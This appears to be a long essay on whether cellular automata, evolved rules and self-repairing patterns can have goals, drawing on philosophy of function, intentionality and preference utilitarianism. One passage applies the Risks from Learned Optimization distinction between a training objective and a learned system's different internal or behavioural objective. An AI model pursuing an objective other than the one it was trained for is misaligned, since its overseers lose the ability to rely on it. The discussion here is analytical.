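Suppose a ring of 100 cells has 60 white cells followed by 40 black ones. After 40 steps, the chequered region has replaced all the black cells and left 20 white ones. The collision that removes the last of the black creates a new border, which moves back through the 80 chequered cells at three cells per step and leaves white behind it. The far edge of the chequered region is still moving away at one cell per step, so the new border catches it after another 40 steps, and the whole ring is white. If the sizes were swapped,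 the ring would turn black in the same way. The ring in effect compares the lengths of the two regions, although each cell responds only to cells within three places of it.

Crutchfield and colleagues tested this account by building models that contain only the particles, their speeds and the results of their collisions. For the best rule, the model predicted an accuracy of 77.5 per cent, exactly what they had measured. For five of its ancestors, the predictions were off by zero to six percentage points. The particles are therefore a real pattern by Dennett's standards, and the description that uses them mentions no aims.

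The rule's ancestry also shows what biologists call an *exaptation*, a trait that arises without a use and later acquires one. Chequered regions first appeared in generation 8. When the researchers altered the table so that these regions could not spread, the rule's accuracy did not change. By generation 17, the same alteration reduced a descendant's accuracy from 59.5 to 54 per cent.

### Why no rule is always right

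Later searches found rules that were right on about 86 per cent of the 149-cell rings. Land and Belew proved in 1995 that no single two-state rule gives the right answer for every ring size, so better searching can't remove all the errors. *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees* (2011) extends the result to rules that involve chance.

A perfect rule could never let the majority colour change before it reached its answer. If a mostly black ring passed through a mostly white state, the rule would have to turn that state white, which is the wrong answer for the original ring. But the rule must sometimes change the number of black cells, or it would never reach a solid colour. We can build a ring by repeating a stretch of cells in which the number changes, then adding a solid block to make the two colours almost equal in number. The block stays solid except perhaps near its ends,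 and with enough repeats the changes in the other cells add up to flip the majority.

Rule 232, for example, deletes a black cell with white on both sides. A ring made of ten copies of white-white-black followed by 11 black cells has 41 cells, 21 of them black. After one step only 12 are black, so the majority is now white. A rule that preserves the majority in this ring must still change the number of black cells somewhere, and we can use that change to build another ring in which the majority is reversed.

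*Two-dimensional traffic rules and the density classification problem* (2016) notes that rules involving chance can make the error as small as we like, though never zero. Two ordinary rules used one after the other can do better still. Fukś, in *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules*, gets perfect results by running rule 184 and then rule 232. Under rule 184 each black cell moves one place to the right if that place is white, which spreads the black cells out without changing their number. Rule 232 then takes local majorities. Here they classify a ring of seven cells, four of them black:

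```
start      1 1 1 0 1 0 0
rule 184   1 1 0 1 0 1 0
rule 184   1 0 1 0 1 0 1
rule 184   0 1 0 1 0 1 1
rule 184   1 0 1 0 1 1 0
rule 232   0 1 0 1 1 1 1
rule 232   1 0 1 1 1 1 1
rule 232   1 1 1 1 1 1 1
```

The switch between rules has to happen after about half as many steps as there are cells, but no cell has information about the length of the ring. Crutchfield and colleagues point out that this needs a central controller. The perfect solution therefore includes a clock outside the grid, which the designer has to set.

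In *Cellular Automata with a Purpose*, the computer scientist Alan Creak (1994) objected that the evolved rules do not solve the majority problem at all, and suggested that they may instead be "a reliable way to solve some other, unidentified, problem". Any automaton with stable end states sorts its starting states into groups, though usually nobody can define the groups without mentioning the automaton. A rule therefore always solves some problem perfectly, just as a deterministic policy always fits some goal.

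We can describe the block rule as checking whether the ring contains seven black cells in a row. This is a better description than "finds the majority, badly", and it predicts the rule's failure on long rings. Nobody has a comparably short alternative for the best signalling rule, so "finds the majority, with mistakes" is still the most useful brief description of it. The case for an as-if goal is therefore stronger for the signalling rule, even though both rules came from the same procedure with the same scoring.

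### Growing a picture

A more recent kind of automaton replaces the rule table with a small neural network, which every cell runs on its own state and its neighbours' states. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), it grew out of a collaboration between the Google researcher Alexander Mordvintsev and the biologist Michael Levin, who wanted to understand how organisms take shape. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, 2020), training adjusts the network until a single starting cell grows into a chosen picture, such as a lizard.

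When the researchers trained only for growth, some patterns grew uncontrollably after the picture was complete and others decayed, though a few were nearly stable or even regrew missing parts. When the researchers also trained the picture to last, it often developed some ability to repair itself, even though they had not trained it to do so. Repair became much stronger when they damaged the patterns during training.

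A persistent lizard and a damage-trained lizard may both regrow a missing leg, but only the damage-trained one was trained to do so. The trained network contains no separate copy of the picture that we could swap for another, so we have to change the network that all the cells share to get a different animal. This is much like how we had to replace rule 254 with rule 128 to change where the ring ended up.

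Later work has moved away from fixed pictures. The Lenia patterns of 2025 came from a search that rewarded reaching a place, and they also survived obstacles that were new to them. *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) studies neural automata that copy themselves in an open-ended setting, with no target picture to match. It measures diversity partly by counting cell types over time. The researchers round each cell's value to one decimal place and treat each rounded value as a type, which gives six types in some runs and 11 in others. In their simplest illustration, one type falls from five cells to three and then two, which they interpret as a species dying out.

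No maker wanted that species to survive, so its extinction is not a failure in the way a misshapen lizard is. But copying makes another source of purpose possible. If copies pass on their differences, and some differences lead to more copies, selection can happen inside the grid without anyone choosing what to select.

### Numbers that sort themselves

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) make a stronger claim about even simpler programs in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*. They took three standard methods for sorting a list and gave each number its own copy of the instructions. In their version of bubble sort, a number swaps places with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. In insertion sort, a number moves left past a larger neighbour once everything to its left is in order. In selection sort, each number's target is the leftmost place, and the target shifts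 one place right if a smaller number is already there. They also "froze" some numbers so that they could not move on their own.

They call any target a "goal" if a system can still reach it, to some extent, despite obstacles, so the rule 254 ring has one too. Their more interesting claim is that the lists showed two abilities nobody had programmed.

One is "delayed gratification", or moving away from a goal in order to reach it later. The researchers measured order by the share of numbers that are larger than the number before them, and this share sometimes fell before rising. Their index of such detours rose from 0.24 to 0.37 in bubble sort as the number of frozen cells went from none to three, and from 1.10 to 1.19 in insertion sort. They concluded that the lists backtrack more when there are obstacles.

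The detours seem to come from the choice of measure. When bubble sort turns 2 4 1 3 into 2 1 4 3, the share of numbers in order falls from three quarters to a half. But the number of pairs in the wrong order also falls, from three to two. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order always corrects exactly one pair, whether or not other numbers are frozen. The newsletter *Computer Things* says that every swap in bubble sort leaves the list more ordered, and mentions this as a useful feature.

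The study's figures fit this. A random list of 100 numbers has 4,950 pairs, and on average 2,475 of them are in the wrong order. Bubble sort averaged 2,448.8 swaps and insertion sort 2,482.8, as we would expect if every swap corrected one pair and none was a detour. This argument doesn't cover selection sort, which can swap distant numbers, but the researchers found no clear increase in its detours as they froze more cells.

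The other ability is clustering. Zhang and colleagues assigned different methods at random to the numbers in one list. No number could detect which method its neighbours used, yet numbers using the same method tended to gather together partway through the sort. The measure of clustering starts at 0.5. As a control, the researchers also ran lists in which the two labels stood for identical methods:

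| Mix | Highest clustering | Control |
|---|---|---|
| bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The likely cause is a difference in speed. Selection sort needs about 1,100 swaps, while the other two need about 2,450, so its numbers reach their places first and end up near each other. The researchers tested this with lists containing many equal numbers, where clusters can survive in a fully sorted list. The clusters lasted in both mixes that included selection sort, and they accept that differences in speed could explain the effect.

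They nevertheless write that the cells prefer to associate with their "kin", and that clustering can aim for a specific value such as 0.69. The explanation by speed predicts more. If speed causes the clustering, bubble and insertion sort, which are about equally fast, should cluster least, as they did, whereas a preference for kin gives no reason for the mixes to differ. To show that 0.69 was a target, someone would have to scatter the clusters halfway through and see whether they formed again at that level.

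In *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, the forum user vladiim relays another criticism, this one from the podcaster Brett Hall. Hall argues that once each number acts for itself, we are no longer studying the original algorithm, and that simple local rules are well known to produce unexpected patterns. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that ordinary bubble sort has hidden abilities. It has less force against the study, which describes the change openly and compares the two versions. Zhang and colleagues also say that no magic is involved and that everything follows from the rules. They disagree with their critics about whether words like "prefer" help us to predict such systems. On the evidence of clustering, such words don't help us to predict them.

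In another experiment, half the methods sorted in ascending order and half in descending order. The lists stopped changing when they were between 38 and 74 per cent sorted, depending on the mix of methods. Each number moved according to its instructions throughout, and nobody had intended any of these results.

### Three ways to say whose objective it is

Suppose 128 coin tosses happen to produce the table of the best signalling rule. The coin-tossed rule and the original will behave identically on every ring of cells, including in their mistakes. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways of assigning an objective, and these differ in how they treat the two rules.

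The philosopher Larry Wright argued in *Functions* (1973) that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but we have hearts because they pump. Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) ties function more closely to copying, so that a part's function is to do what helped its ancestors get copied. On either account, the evolved rule has the function of finding the majority, because the genetic algorithm kept its ancestors for doing so, and it fails at that function when it gets a ring of 149 cells wrong.

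The coin-toss twin makes the same mistake but has not failed at anything. Millikan accepts a similar conclusion about people. She holds that an exact double of a person, formed by accident, would have no beliefs or intentions because it lacked the right history. On Wright's account, the twin could acquire a function later. If an engineer keeps the coin-toss rule because it finds majorities, then finding majorities is why it is there. Something similar happened to a rule that Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin invented to study reliable computation, which other researchers later used as a standard for the majority task. Crutchfield and colleagues note that the best evolved rule behaves very much like it.

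A rule's history does not always settle what its function is. The genetic algorithm scored its tables only on rings of 149 cells, so "find the majority" and "find the majority on rings of 149" explain their survival equally well. The block rule's errors on 999 cells count as failures only if its function is the first of these. The same difficulty arose with the doubling rule that breaks down at width 24. The chequered regions also had no function yet in generation 8, since no ancestor had survived because of them.

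Another approach is to ignore a system's history and examine the finished system. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) is about machine learning, where a training process selects programs by one objective and may produce a program that pursues another. The paper calls a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. It distinguishes this internal objective from the *behavioural objective*, which is what the system appears to pursue and which a system can have without searching.

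The block rule's behavioural objective is to turn the ring black if it contains a long enough black block. This matches the training objective on most training rings but differs from it on long rings. The best signalling rule's behavioural objective appears to be the majority itself. Neither rule has an internal objective in this sense, because each cell looks up its next colour in a table and nothing compares alternatives.

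Even if the particles are representations, they represent the ring's current state, and nothing in the ring represents how it ought to end up. The same is true of the coin-toss twin, which has the same particles. Crutchfield and colleagues say that the particles carry information about the sizes of regions, and *Syntactic Autonomy* treats them as an example of symbols emerging in a simple system. Creak is more sceptical. He argues that the regions between the particles do the computing, and that some of the reasoning we read into them is invalid. For example, a chequered region should mean equal numbers of black and white cells, but it can spread into cells that are all white.

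*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. If a device swapped black and white on every finished ring before anyone scored it, the best signalling rule would be wrong more than three times in four. Had the device been there from the start, the genetic algorithm would have discarded this rule and kept others. If someone installed the device after evolution had finished, the rule would stay the same and the errors would continue. So the evolved rule meets the definition only if we count the process that made it as part of the system. The coin-toss twin doesn't meet it either way, because the coins would have landed the same way with or without the device.

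| Question | Evolved rule | Coin-toss twin |
|---|---|---|
| Is it there because it finds majorities? | yes | no |
| Does it behave as if it were trying to? | yes, with errors | yes, with the same errors |
| Does it represent that aim and search for ways to achieve it? | no | no |
| Would the table have been different if its effects had been? | yes, through the genetic algorithm | no |

Creak had already looked for the part of the experiment that learns. The genetic algorithm never changes, and each automaton only applies the table it was given. The tables change from one generation to the next, but a list of numbers can't learn by itself. He concluded that learning needs the algorithm, the automata and the tables together. Adapting to the device that swaps colours seems to need all three as well, so if anything here meets Kenton and colleagues' definition, it is the whole experiment while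 it is running. Once the researchers stop the experiment and copy out the winning table, an automaton using that table will still find majorities, but it can't adapt if finding them stops being useful.

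## Whether real goals need more than goal-like behaviour

The evolved majority rule and its coin-toss twin both behave as if they were looking for the majority. Dennett thinks a system has a goal if describing it as having that goal predicts its behaviour well enough. His critics think a real goal needs something more, such as consciousness, a history of learning, parts that depend on one another, or a body that has to keep rebuilding itself. None of these proposals gives the rule 254 ring a goal, but they differ on larger patterns in a grid.

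### A thirsty lawn

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle (1992) compares three remarks. "I am thirsty" is true because the speaker has a conscious feeling that includes a desire to drink. "My lawn is thirsty" means only that the lawn lacks water, which would make a person thirsty. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" really means that the speaker is very thirsty, but only because French speakers use it that way.

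Philosophers call the directedness of thoughts and desires *intentionality*. In Searle's terms, the speaker's thirst has *intrinsic* intentionality, the French sentence has *derived* intentionality, and the lawn only behaves as if it had intentionality. A glider that "wants" to go down and to the right is like the lawn. The glider streams in the Life chess player are more like the French sentence, because they stand for moves only under somebody's scheme for reading them. Searle doesn't mind people saying that a thermostat perceives the temperature, as long as they don't mean it literally.

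He argues that anyone who denies the distinction must find minds everywhere. A falling stone obeys a law, so it behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth and were following a formula to get there. McGregor and colleagues' theorem that a goal can be found for every deterministic system lends this some support. But Dennett can dismiss the stone's desire, like the lectern's, because assuming it gives us no new predictions.

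Searle's other example is harder to dismiss. He quotes a pharmacology article that calls the gut a highly intelligent organ with a "decision making ability", because it senses the composition of food and adjusts its contractions accordingly. It is useful to describe the gut as having aims, but few people would say that it decides in the way a person does. Dennett can say that the gut has far fewer and cruder aims than a person, but Searle thinks the difference is one of kind, because the gut has no conscious states.

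Searle holds that a system has a mind only if it has the right internal causes, so goal-like behaviour can't establish that it has real goals. Anything that produces consciousness must, in his view, match the brain's power to produce it, and running a program isn't enough. Life's ability to run any program therefore wouldn't give it a mind. He leaves open that silicon chips might have the necessary powers, but they would have them because of their chemistry.

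Searle regards consciousness as a biological process like digestion, but Paul Churchland wrote in a critical review in the London Review of Books that Searle's argument depends on a supposed gulf between the mental and the physical.

### Where people's aims come from

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, replies with a science fiction story. Someone who wants to see the distant future builds a robot to protect the capsule in which they will hibernate for centuries. The robot has to find energy and avoid dangers that its maker can't foresee, so it must form plans of its own. Searle would say that all its aims derive from its maker's.

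Dennett argues that people are in the same position, with their genes in place of the sleeper. Natural selection built human bodies and brains as machines for preserving genes, and human aims came with that design. Nanay (2006) quotes his conclusion that our intentionality is derived "in just the same way that the intentionality of our robots" is.

Natural selection has no aims of its own to pass on, so on this view the chain of borrowed aims has no original source. Dennett accepts this, and in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* he credits Darwin with bringing purpose into the physical world by showing that making a beautiful machine doesn't require knowing how to make it.

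He also accepts that if two accounts of what selection designed something for, such as the plankton's habit, have equally good support, no further fact decides between them. He thinks the same applies to human thoughts, and many people find this view hard to believe.

Searle agrees that thirst is a product of evolution, but he doesn't think this makes it borrowed, because a thirsty person feels thirsty however the capacity arose. Dennett's story therefore shows that an outside origin doesn't disqualify an aim from being real. This supports the case that the robot has real aims, and perhaps that a large enough pattern in Life does too, but it doesn't show that real aims are possible without consciousness.

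### The thermostat and the rat

The philosopher Fred Dretske looked for the difference between real goals and goal-like behaviour in how a system came to be wired. A thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools and switches on the heating. The falling temperature triggers this, but we can also ask why the strip controls the heating and not, say, the garage door. Dretske called the answer the *structuring cause*.

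Lockery and Stich (1989) explain in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* that an engineer wired up the thermostat's strip because its bend indicates the temperature. What the strip indicates therefore helps to explain what it does, but only because the engineer understood it, and the bend need not mean anything to the thermostat.

Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on. At first, the brain state that indicates the light has no effect on the rat's paw. After enough rewards, that state makes the rat press the lever. It does this because it indicates the light, since pressing the lever in the dark brought no food, and no engineer had to understand the signal for the connection to form. Dretske concluded that the state now means something to the rat and that this meaning helps explain the rat's behaviour. In his view, the rat's desire for food is its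 tendency to form such connections when its behaviour is followed by food.

By Dretske's condition, a cell under rule 232 has no goal, because it takes the majority colour from the first step and never learns. But some patterns in Life could meet the condition, since the grid can run a program that learns. Two chess players in Life could make the same moves in every position, but if one did so because a programmer gave it a way of scoring positions and the other because it had learned from its wins and losses, only the second would meet the condition.

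Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that Dretske's conditions are too weak. A program that learns to label photographs of pandas meets them, because an inner state that correlates with pandas comes to produce the label "panda". Yet the program doesn't seem to pursue anything. Its answer to one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next, and its training compares each answer only with the correct label for that photograph. Butlin also requires that a system learn from the later effects of its actions. A chess player that learns to give up a piece now for a win later would meet this requirement.

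Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should count when evolution and design don't. Butlin's simple reply is that otherwise thermostats would count as agents, and so would plants such as the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He admits that this reply is unsatisfying, and it assumes that we already know which things are agents. He suggests instead that an agent needs some independence from the information that went into its original form.

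Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, imagines someone who came into existence exactly five minutes ago. We would still explain what this person did by their reasons, even though they would have no history of learning behind those reasons. Ludwig also argues that Dretske's account is circular. On Dretske's definition, a state has its meaning only after it has come to cause a movement because of what it indicates, so the meaning can't explain why the state came to cause the movement.

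One could reply that "it believes the light is on" is a convenient way to refer to the earlier correlation that explains the behaviour. Ludwig asks why we shouldn't just mention the correlation. Lockery and Stich reach the more limited verdict that Dretske's account agrees well with what was known about conditioning in animals but is a poor model of human beliefs.

### Two animats

The influences among a grid's parts are easier to check than consciousness, which we can't see, or history, which the finished grid may not record. Albantakis (2017) argues in *A Tale of Two Animats* that these influences can show whether there is a single thing present that could have a goal.

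Albantakis's animats are simulated creatures in a world of 16 by 36 units. Blocks fall one at a time, drifting left or right, and an animat moves sideways to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Its brain has at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements, each either on or off. She compares such a brain to a finite cellular automaton with inputs and outputs.

Fifty populations of animats started with unconnected brains and evolved for 60,000 generations. Thirteen populations produced animats that never made a mistake. In six of the thirteen, the brain contained loops, while in the other seven, signals ran only forwards from the sensors to the motors. The description "it tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" fits the behaviour of all thirteen perfectly.

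Albantakis doesn't think we can learn whether this goal means anything to the animat by measuring how much information its brain has about the blocks. Larger animats in a similar world had about 0.6 bits of information about their surroundings beyond what their sensors currently showed. But an observer has to choose which features of the world to look for, and finding information in a brain doesn't show that the brain uses it.

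She turns instead to *integrated information theory*, a theory of consciousness based on how the current state of each part of a system limits the possible past and future states of the other parts. For example, if a gate turns on only when both its inputs are on, finding it on rules out three of the four possible input states a moment earlier. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures roughly how much of this constraint would disappear if we cut the system where the cut removes the least of it.

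Two elements that copy each other have a Φ above zero, because any cut between them breaks a connection that matters. If only the second copies the first, nothing in the pair constrains the first, and Φ is zero. Φ is also zero for every brain in which signals run only forwards. Albantakis describes one such brain as a cascade of switches around which any boundary would be arbitrary. A looped brain that does the same job contains two hidden elements that constrain each other, and she regards this pair as a separate entity with its own boundary. If she is right, an observer doesn't have to choose the boundary, as Abel and colleagues thought.

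Albantakis expects that intrinsic goals need an enormous number of mechanisms, and two elements can form at most three, so she doesn't say that the pair has a goal. Integration is only a requirement, and it seems easy to meet. Under rule 240, each cell takes the colour of its left neighbour. On a ring, this makes any pattern travel round, and since each cell affects the next all the way round, the ring seems to be integrated. On an endless row, any finite stretch has a leftmost cell that nothing else in the stretch affects, so the stretch's Φ is zero. Joining the ends of the stretch makes its cells depend on one another, but it would be odd to say that this gives the ring a goal of rotating its pattern.

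The argument also depends on accepting integrated information theory. Albantakis notes that a network without loops could in principle perform any task if it had enough elements and time, so no test of behaviour could show that only integrated systems have goals. Animats evolved more integrated brains in a harder world, where they had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5. This suggests that loops help to solve hard problems with few parts. Someone who rejects the theory can accept these results and still think that the forward-only animat has as much of a goal as the looped one.

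### Having something at stake

Bedau thought that a marble in a bowl has no goal because its movement benefits no one. The philosopher Hans Jonas had suggested in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that benefit might begin with organisms. Unlike a stone, which can go on existing by doing nothing, an organism lasts only as long as it keeps replacing its own material, so it has something at stake in what it does.

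In the 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called a system *autopoietic*, or self-making, if its processes produce the parts that carry out those processes. They and Ricardo Uribe illustrated this in 1974 with a simulation on a grid. A catalyst turned nearby particles into links, the links joined into a membrane around the catalyst, and new links replaced those that decayed. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), added that an agent must regulate its exchanges with its surroundings according to a norm that comes from its self-maintenance.

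Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, draws on this tradition to argue that no algorithm has goals of its own. A cell makes its own proteins, maintains the conditions in which they fold and fit together, and controls what passes through its membrane. Its primary goal is to keep doing this, and nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm gets its instructions and objectives from people, and Jaeger holds that it acts only on someone's behalf.

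This describes the evolved majority rules well, since researchers chose the task, but nobody supplied an objective for rule 30 or rule 254. Jaeger could answer that people still supplied the rule and the computer that runs it. But organisms don't make the laws of physics either. They make structures such as membranes that work within those laws, and a pattern in Life might do the same within Life's rule. A goal that came from someone else can also be one's own, since a child who takes up chess to please a parent may come to want very much to win.

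López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, work within the same tradition but think parts of it treat agency as something that simply comes with life, appearing at some vague threshold without explanation. Calling cells agents because they are alive doesn't show us what to look for in a new case. They also think staying in existence, or returning to a preferred state, is too weak a test. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all do one or the other, but a user sets the standard a thermostat maintains, while a cell's standard arises from its own activity.

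They separate four conditions that other accounts tend to run together. The last column applies each to a machine in Life:

| Condition | What it requires | What a Life machine might do |
|---|---|---|
| autonomy | rebuilding the structures it depends on, while taking in material | replace its own broken parts, using gliders from outside |
| goal-directedness | activity that favours its own survival | restore the parts it needs to keep working |
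| agency | adjusting to its surroundings in advance | detect an approaching glider and put an eater in its path |
| open-endedness | remaking what it senses, how it acts and what it needs | build new kinds of detector and come to rely on them |

López-Díaz and Gershenson want evidence for each of these, including experiments that interfere with the system. They don't regard them as stages that every system must pass through in order.

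### Would a self-repairing pattern qualify?

The eater fails even the condition of autonomy, because it can't regrow its corner without debris from a glider. A block is no better, because it survives as Jonas's stone does, by doing nothing. The glider is a stronger candidate, since its cells keep changing and its processes form a closed network, as Beer and colleagues found. But it takes in no material and can't restore itself after most kinds of damage.

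Suppose someone builds a much larger machine that finds and replaces its own damaged parts, including the parts that do the repairs. It would still differ from an organism because live cells in Life can appear without using anything up, so the machine wouldn't need food. Its designer could compensate by making it use incoming gliders as building material. If the gliders stopped coming, it would eventually fall apart. This machine seems to meet the conditions for autonomy and goal-directedness, if gliders can count as material. If it also put eaters in place before stray gliders arrived, it would have a reasonable claim to agency.

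López-Díaz and Gershenson contrast living things with systems confined to a fixed set of rules from outside. No pattern can change Life's rule, but organisms can't change the laws of physics either, so a fixed rule alone doesn't seem to rule out real goals. The deciding factor is presumably whether a system can remake the structures that direct its own activity, which the machine can do to some extent.

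Jaeger raises the other obstacle, which is that organisms have no separate software, whereas computers keep software as independent of hardware as possible. The machine repairs its eaters but does nothing to maintain the computer that the grid depends on. Animals don't maintain the sun either, but their tissues wear out, and their repairs have to deal with that wear. The machine in Life would face only the dangers that somebody had put on the grid.

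### A pattern that reads itself

López-Díaz and Gershenson credit von Neumann with showing that open-ended construction requires a description distinct from the machinery that interprets it. The physicist Jochen Szangolies thinks the same distinction could explain how a pattern represents something to itself. The philosophy blog Conscious Entities reviewed his paper, *Von Neumann Minds: Intentional Automata*, and Szangolies explained and defended it in the comments.

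He starts from a familiar problem about meaning. A picture of an apple represents an apple to someone who recognises it. If people recognise apples using pictures in their heads, something in the head must recognise those pictures too. That inner viewer would need its own pictures, which would need another viewer, and so on without end.

Von Neumann's self-copying machine avoids a similar regress, in which a complete plan of the machine would seem to need a plan of the plan. The machine uses one description in two ways. It first follows the description as instructions for building a new body. It then copies the description symbol by symbol, without interpreting it, and attaches the copy to the new body. The offspring therefore gets everything it needs to reproduce, even though the description covers only the body.

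Szangolies defines meaning by action. If one pattern makes a second pattern build a third, the third is what the first means to the second. A self-reproducing pattern carries its own instructions and makes itself build something, so it means something to itself without needing an outside reader. If a signal from the senses alters the pattern, the altered pattern may build a different pattern instead of a copy, and that new pattern can guide an action. The original pattern would then be about something beyond itself.

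In Szangolies's model, a creature's brain is a cellular automaton containing many such patterns. The senses set the conditions on the grid, and the patterns that reproduce best under those conditions come to reflect the creature's surroundings and control its behaviour. He offers the model as proof that this is possible, and says it doesn't explain consciousness.

A commenter called Ihtio asked whether a waterfall means something to the rock it strikes, since it makes the rock vibrate. Szangolies replied that the rock only reacts, whereas an action can succeed or fail. Reaching for an apple succeeds only if there is an apple, which is why the action is about an apple. This may be an adequate account of meaning, but it doesn't easily explain goals, because an action can succeed only if it already has an aim. Competition among the patterns might supply a standard of success, but then the aim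 would come from selection and not from the pattern's reading of itself.

The blog's author, Peter, praised the proposal as a novel way out of the regress but thought it left the content of a representation too open. Szangolies agreed that this was a problem. An oddly shaped pear might set off the same pattern as an apple, and making apple sauce requires a working stove as well as an apple. He suggested that the pattern represents whatever both sets it off and is necessary for the action to succeed. This rules out the pear, which won't make apple sauce, and the stove, which doesn't set off the pattern. Another commenter, Charles, argued that a system which says "flower" on seeing one must have learned the word from a teacher, so the word's meaning would still be derived.

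Szangolies also acknowledges a gap that matters more for objectives. Even if a pattern can be about an apple, his construction doesn't determine whether it believes there is an apple or wants there to be one. He suggests that beliefs and desires lead to different actions, so that a creature that wants an apple would try to bring one about. If so, we would have to go back to the creature's behaviour to tell whether the pattern had a goal.

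## Preferences in cellular automata and moral concern

Preference utilitarians think the best outcome is the one that satisfies everyone's preferences most fully in total. To apply this view to a cellular automaton, they need to know which things in it have preferences, and a description of the automaton doesn't identify them. Oesterheld (2016), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, treats a cellular automaton as the whole world and proposes a formula for the welfare of everything in it. The essayist Brian Tomasik, whose comments helped with that paper, thinks even very simple systems may have some moral weight. Others hold that a preference has no moral weight if its owner can't feel anything.

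### A world made only of cells

Earlier formal versions of utilitarianism put agents outside the world they act on and give each one a utility function, a rule that assigns every outcome a number. Oesterheld objects that animals are part of the physical world and that their preferences come from physical processes. A cellular automaton consists only of cells, so we have to ask which cells make up an agent and what that agent wants.

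A *structure* is any finite set of cells with particular colours. It could be an eater, half a glider or three cells far apart. To find out what a structure wants, Oesterheld imagines that somebody chose it in order to achieve something, and uses Bayes' theorem to infer what that was:

P(*u* | *str*@*i*) = P(*str*@*i* | *u*) × P(*u*) ÷ P(*str*@*i*)

Here *str*@*i* means that the structure *str* exists at step *i*, and *u* is a utility function that scores whole histories of the grid. P(*u*) is the prior, or how plausible *u* is before we look at the structure. P(*str*@*i* | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise *u* would pick this structure. P(*str*@*i*) is the average of that probability over all utility functions, weighted by their priors. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

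The structure's welfare is then:

U(*str*@*i*) = Σᵤ P(*u* | *str*@*i*) × *u*(*h*)

Here *h* is the actual history, and Σᵤ is a sum over every possible utility function. A structure does well if the actual history scores highly on the goals it probably has. The welfare of the whole world is the sum of the welfare of every structure at every step.

Nobody chose the structure, and Oesterheld accepts that "true intentions" don't exist in a purely physical world. The formula therefore relies on as-if goals, inferred by imagining that they belonged to a maker. Unlike Orseau and colleagues' calculation, it doesn't test whether "device" would be a better description of the structure.

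### A calculation with three cells

Take a ring of 20 cells that follows rule 254 and starts with a single black cell. Our structure is that cell and its two white neighbours. We consider only two utility functions. One is 1 if these three cells end up black and 0 otherwise. The other is always 0, which represents indifference. Suppose both are equally plausible beforehand.

Three cells have eight possible arrangements. One black cell is enough for the cells to end up black, so someone who wanted that outcome could choose any arrangement except all white, and would pick ours with probability 1/7. Someone who didn't care would pick it with probability 1/8.

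| | Wants the three cells black | Doesn't care |
|---|---|---|
| prior | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| probability of choosing this structure | 1/7 | 1/8 |
| probability given the structure | 8/15 | 7/15 |
| utility of the actual history | 1 | 0 |
| contribution to welfare | 8/15 | 0 |

The structure's welfare is 8/15, or about 0.53. The probability that it wants to be black stays close to one half because almost any other arrangement would have led to the same outcome. Oesterheld intends this result. For example, entropy increases around nearly everything, so its increase around an object is not evidence that the object prefers it.

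Under rule 204, cells never change colour, so the three cells end up black only if they all start black. If we find them black, the same calculation gives a probability of 8/9 that they want to be black, and a welfare of 0.89. The formula assigns a higher probability of wanting to be black to cells that can't do anything than to cells that turn a whole ring black.

### How much depends on the prior

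Oesterheld suggests a prior that halves a goal's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. If "these three cells end up black" takes ten more bits than "nothing matters", the welfare in our first example falls from 0.53 to about 0.001. The number of bits depends on the language we use to describe the goals, and Oesterheld calls the prior ultimately subjective.

The prior is meant to exclude goals tailored to fit a structure, and sometimes it does. Suppose we find 30 black cells under rule 204, and that wanting them to be black takes 20 bits more to describe than not caring. Someone who didn't care would choose this arrangement only once in 2³⁰ times, so the odds are 2³⁰ ÷ 2²⁰, or about 1,000 to 1, that the cells want to be black. If the colours were irregular, describing the goal would take roughly another 30 bits to list them, and the odds would be about a million to one against.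 The prior therefore excludes the goal of keeping an irregular pattern but leaves the black row with a strong preference, which is always satisfied.

Oesterheld acknowledges that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison between histories. Nobody can compute the full formula to check, but the example suggests that the worry is justified.

The scale of the utilities also matters, because doubling every number in a utility function doubles its weight in the total without changing the preferences it represents. Oesterheld mentions limiting utilities to a range such as 0 to 1, but otherwise sets the problem aside. Even within that range, someone has to choose a utility for a structure that has no preferences. If it is 0, as in our example, the structure scores the same as one whose preferences are completely frustrated, and if it is 1, the same as one whose preferences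 are fully satisfied.

### Every set of cells counts

The formula counts every finite set of cells, connected or not, which avoids the need to draw boundaries around agents. But a ring of 20 cells has more than a million such sets at each step, and many are near-duplicates. Under rule 204, for example, adding any fourth cell to the three black ones makes a larger structure that the formula counts separately. The fourth cell's colour doesn't affect the others, so the larger structure also has an 8/9 probability of wanting those three to be black. The ring contains 131,072 structures that include the three cells, and inserting one more white cell anywhere would double that number, so the importance of the three cells depends on how much empty space surrounds them.

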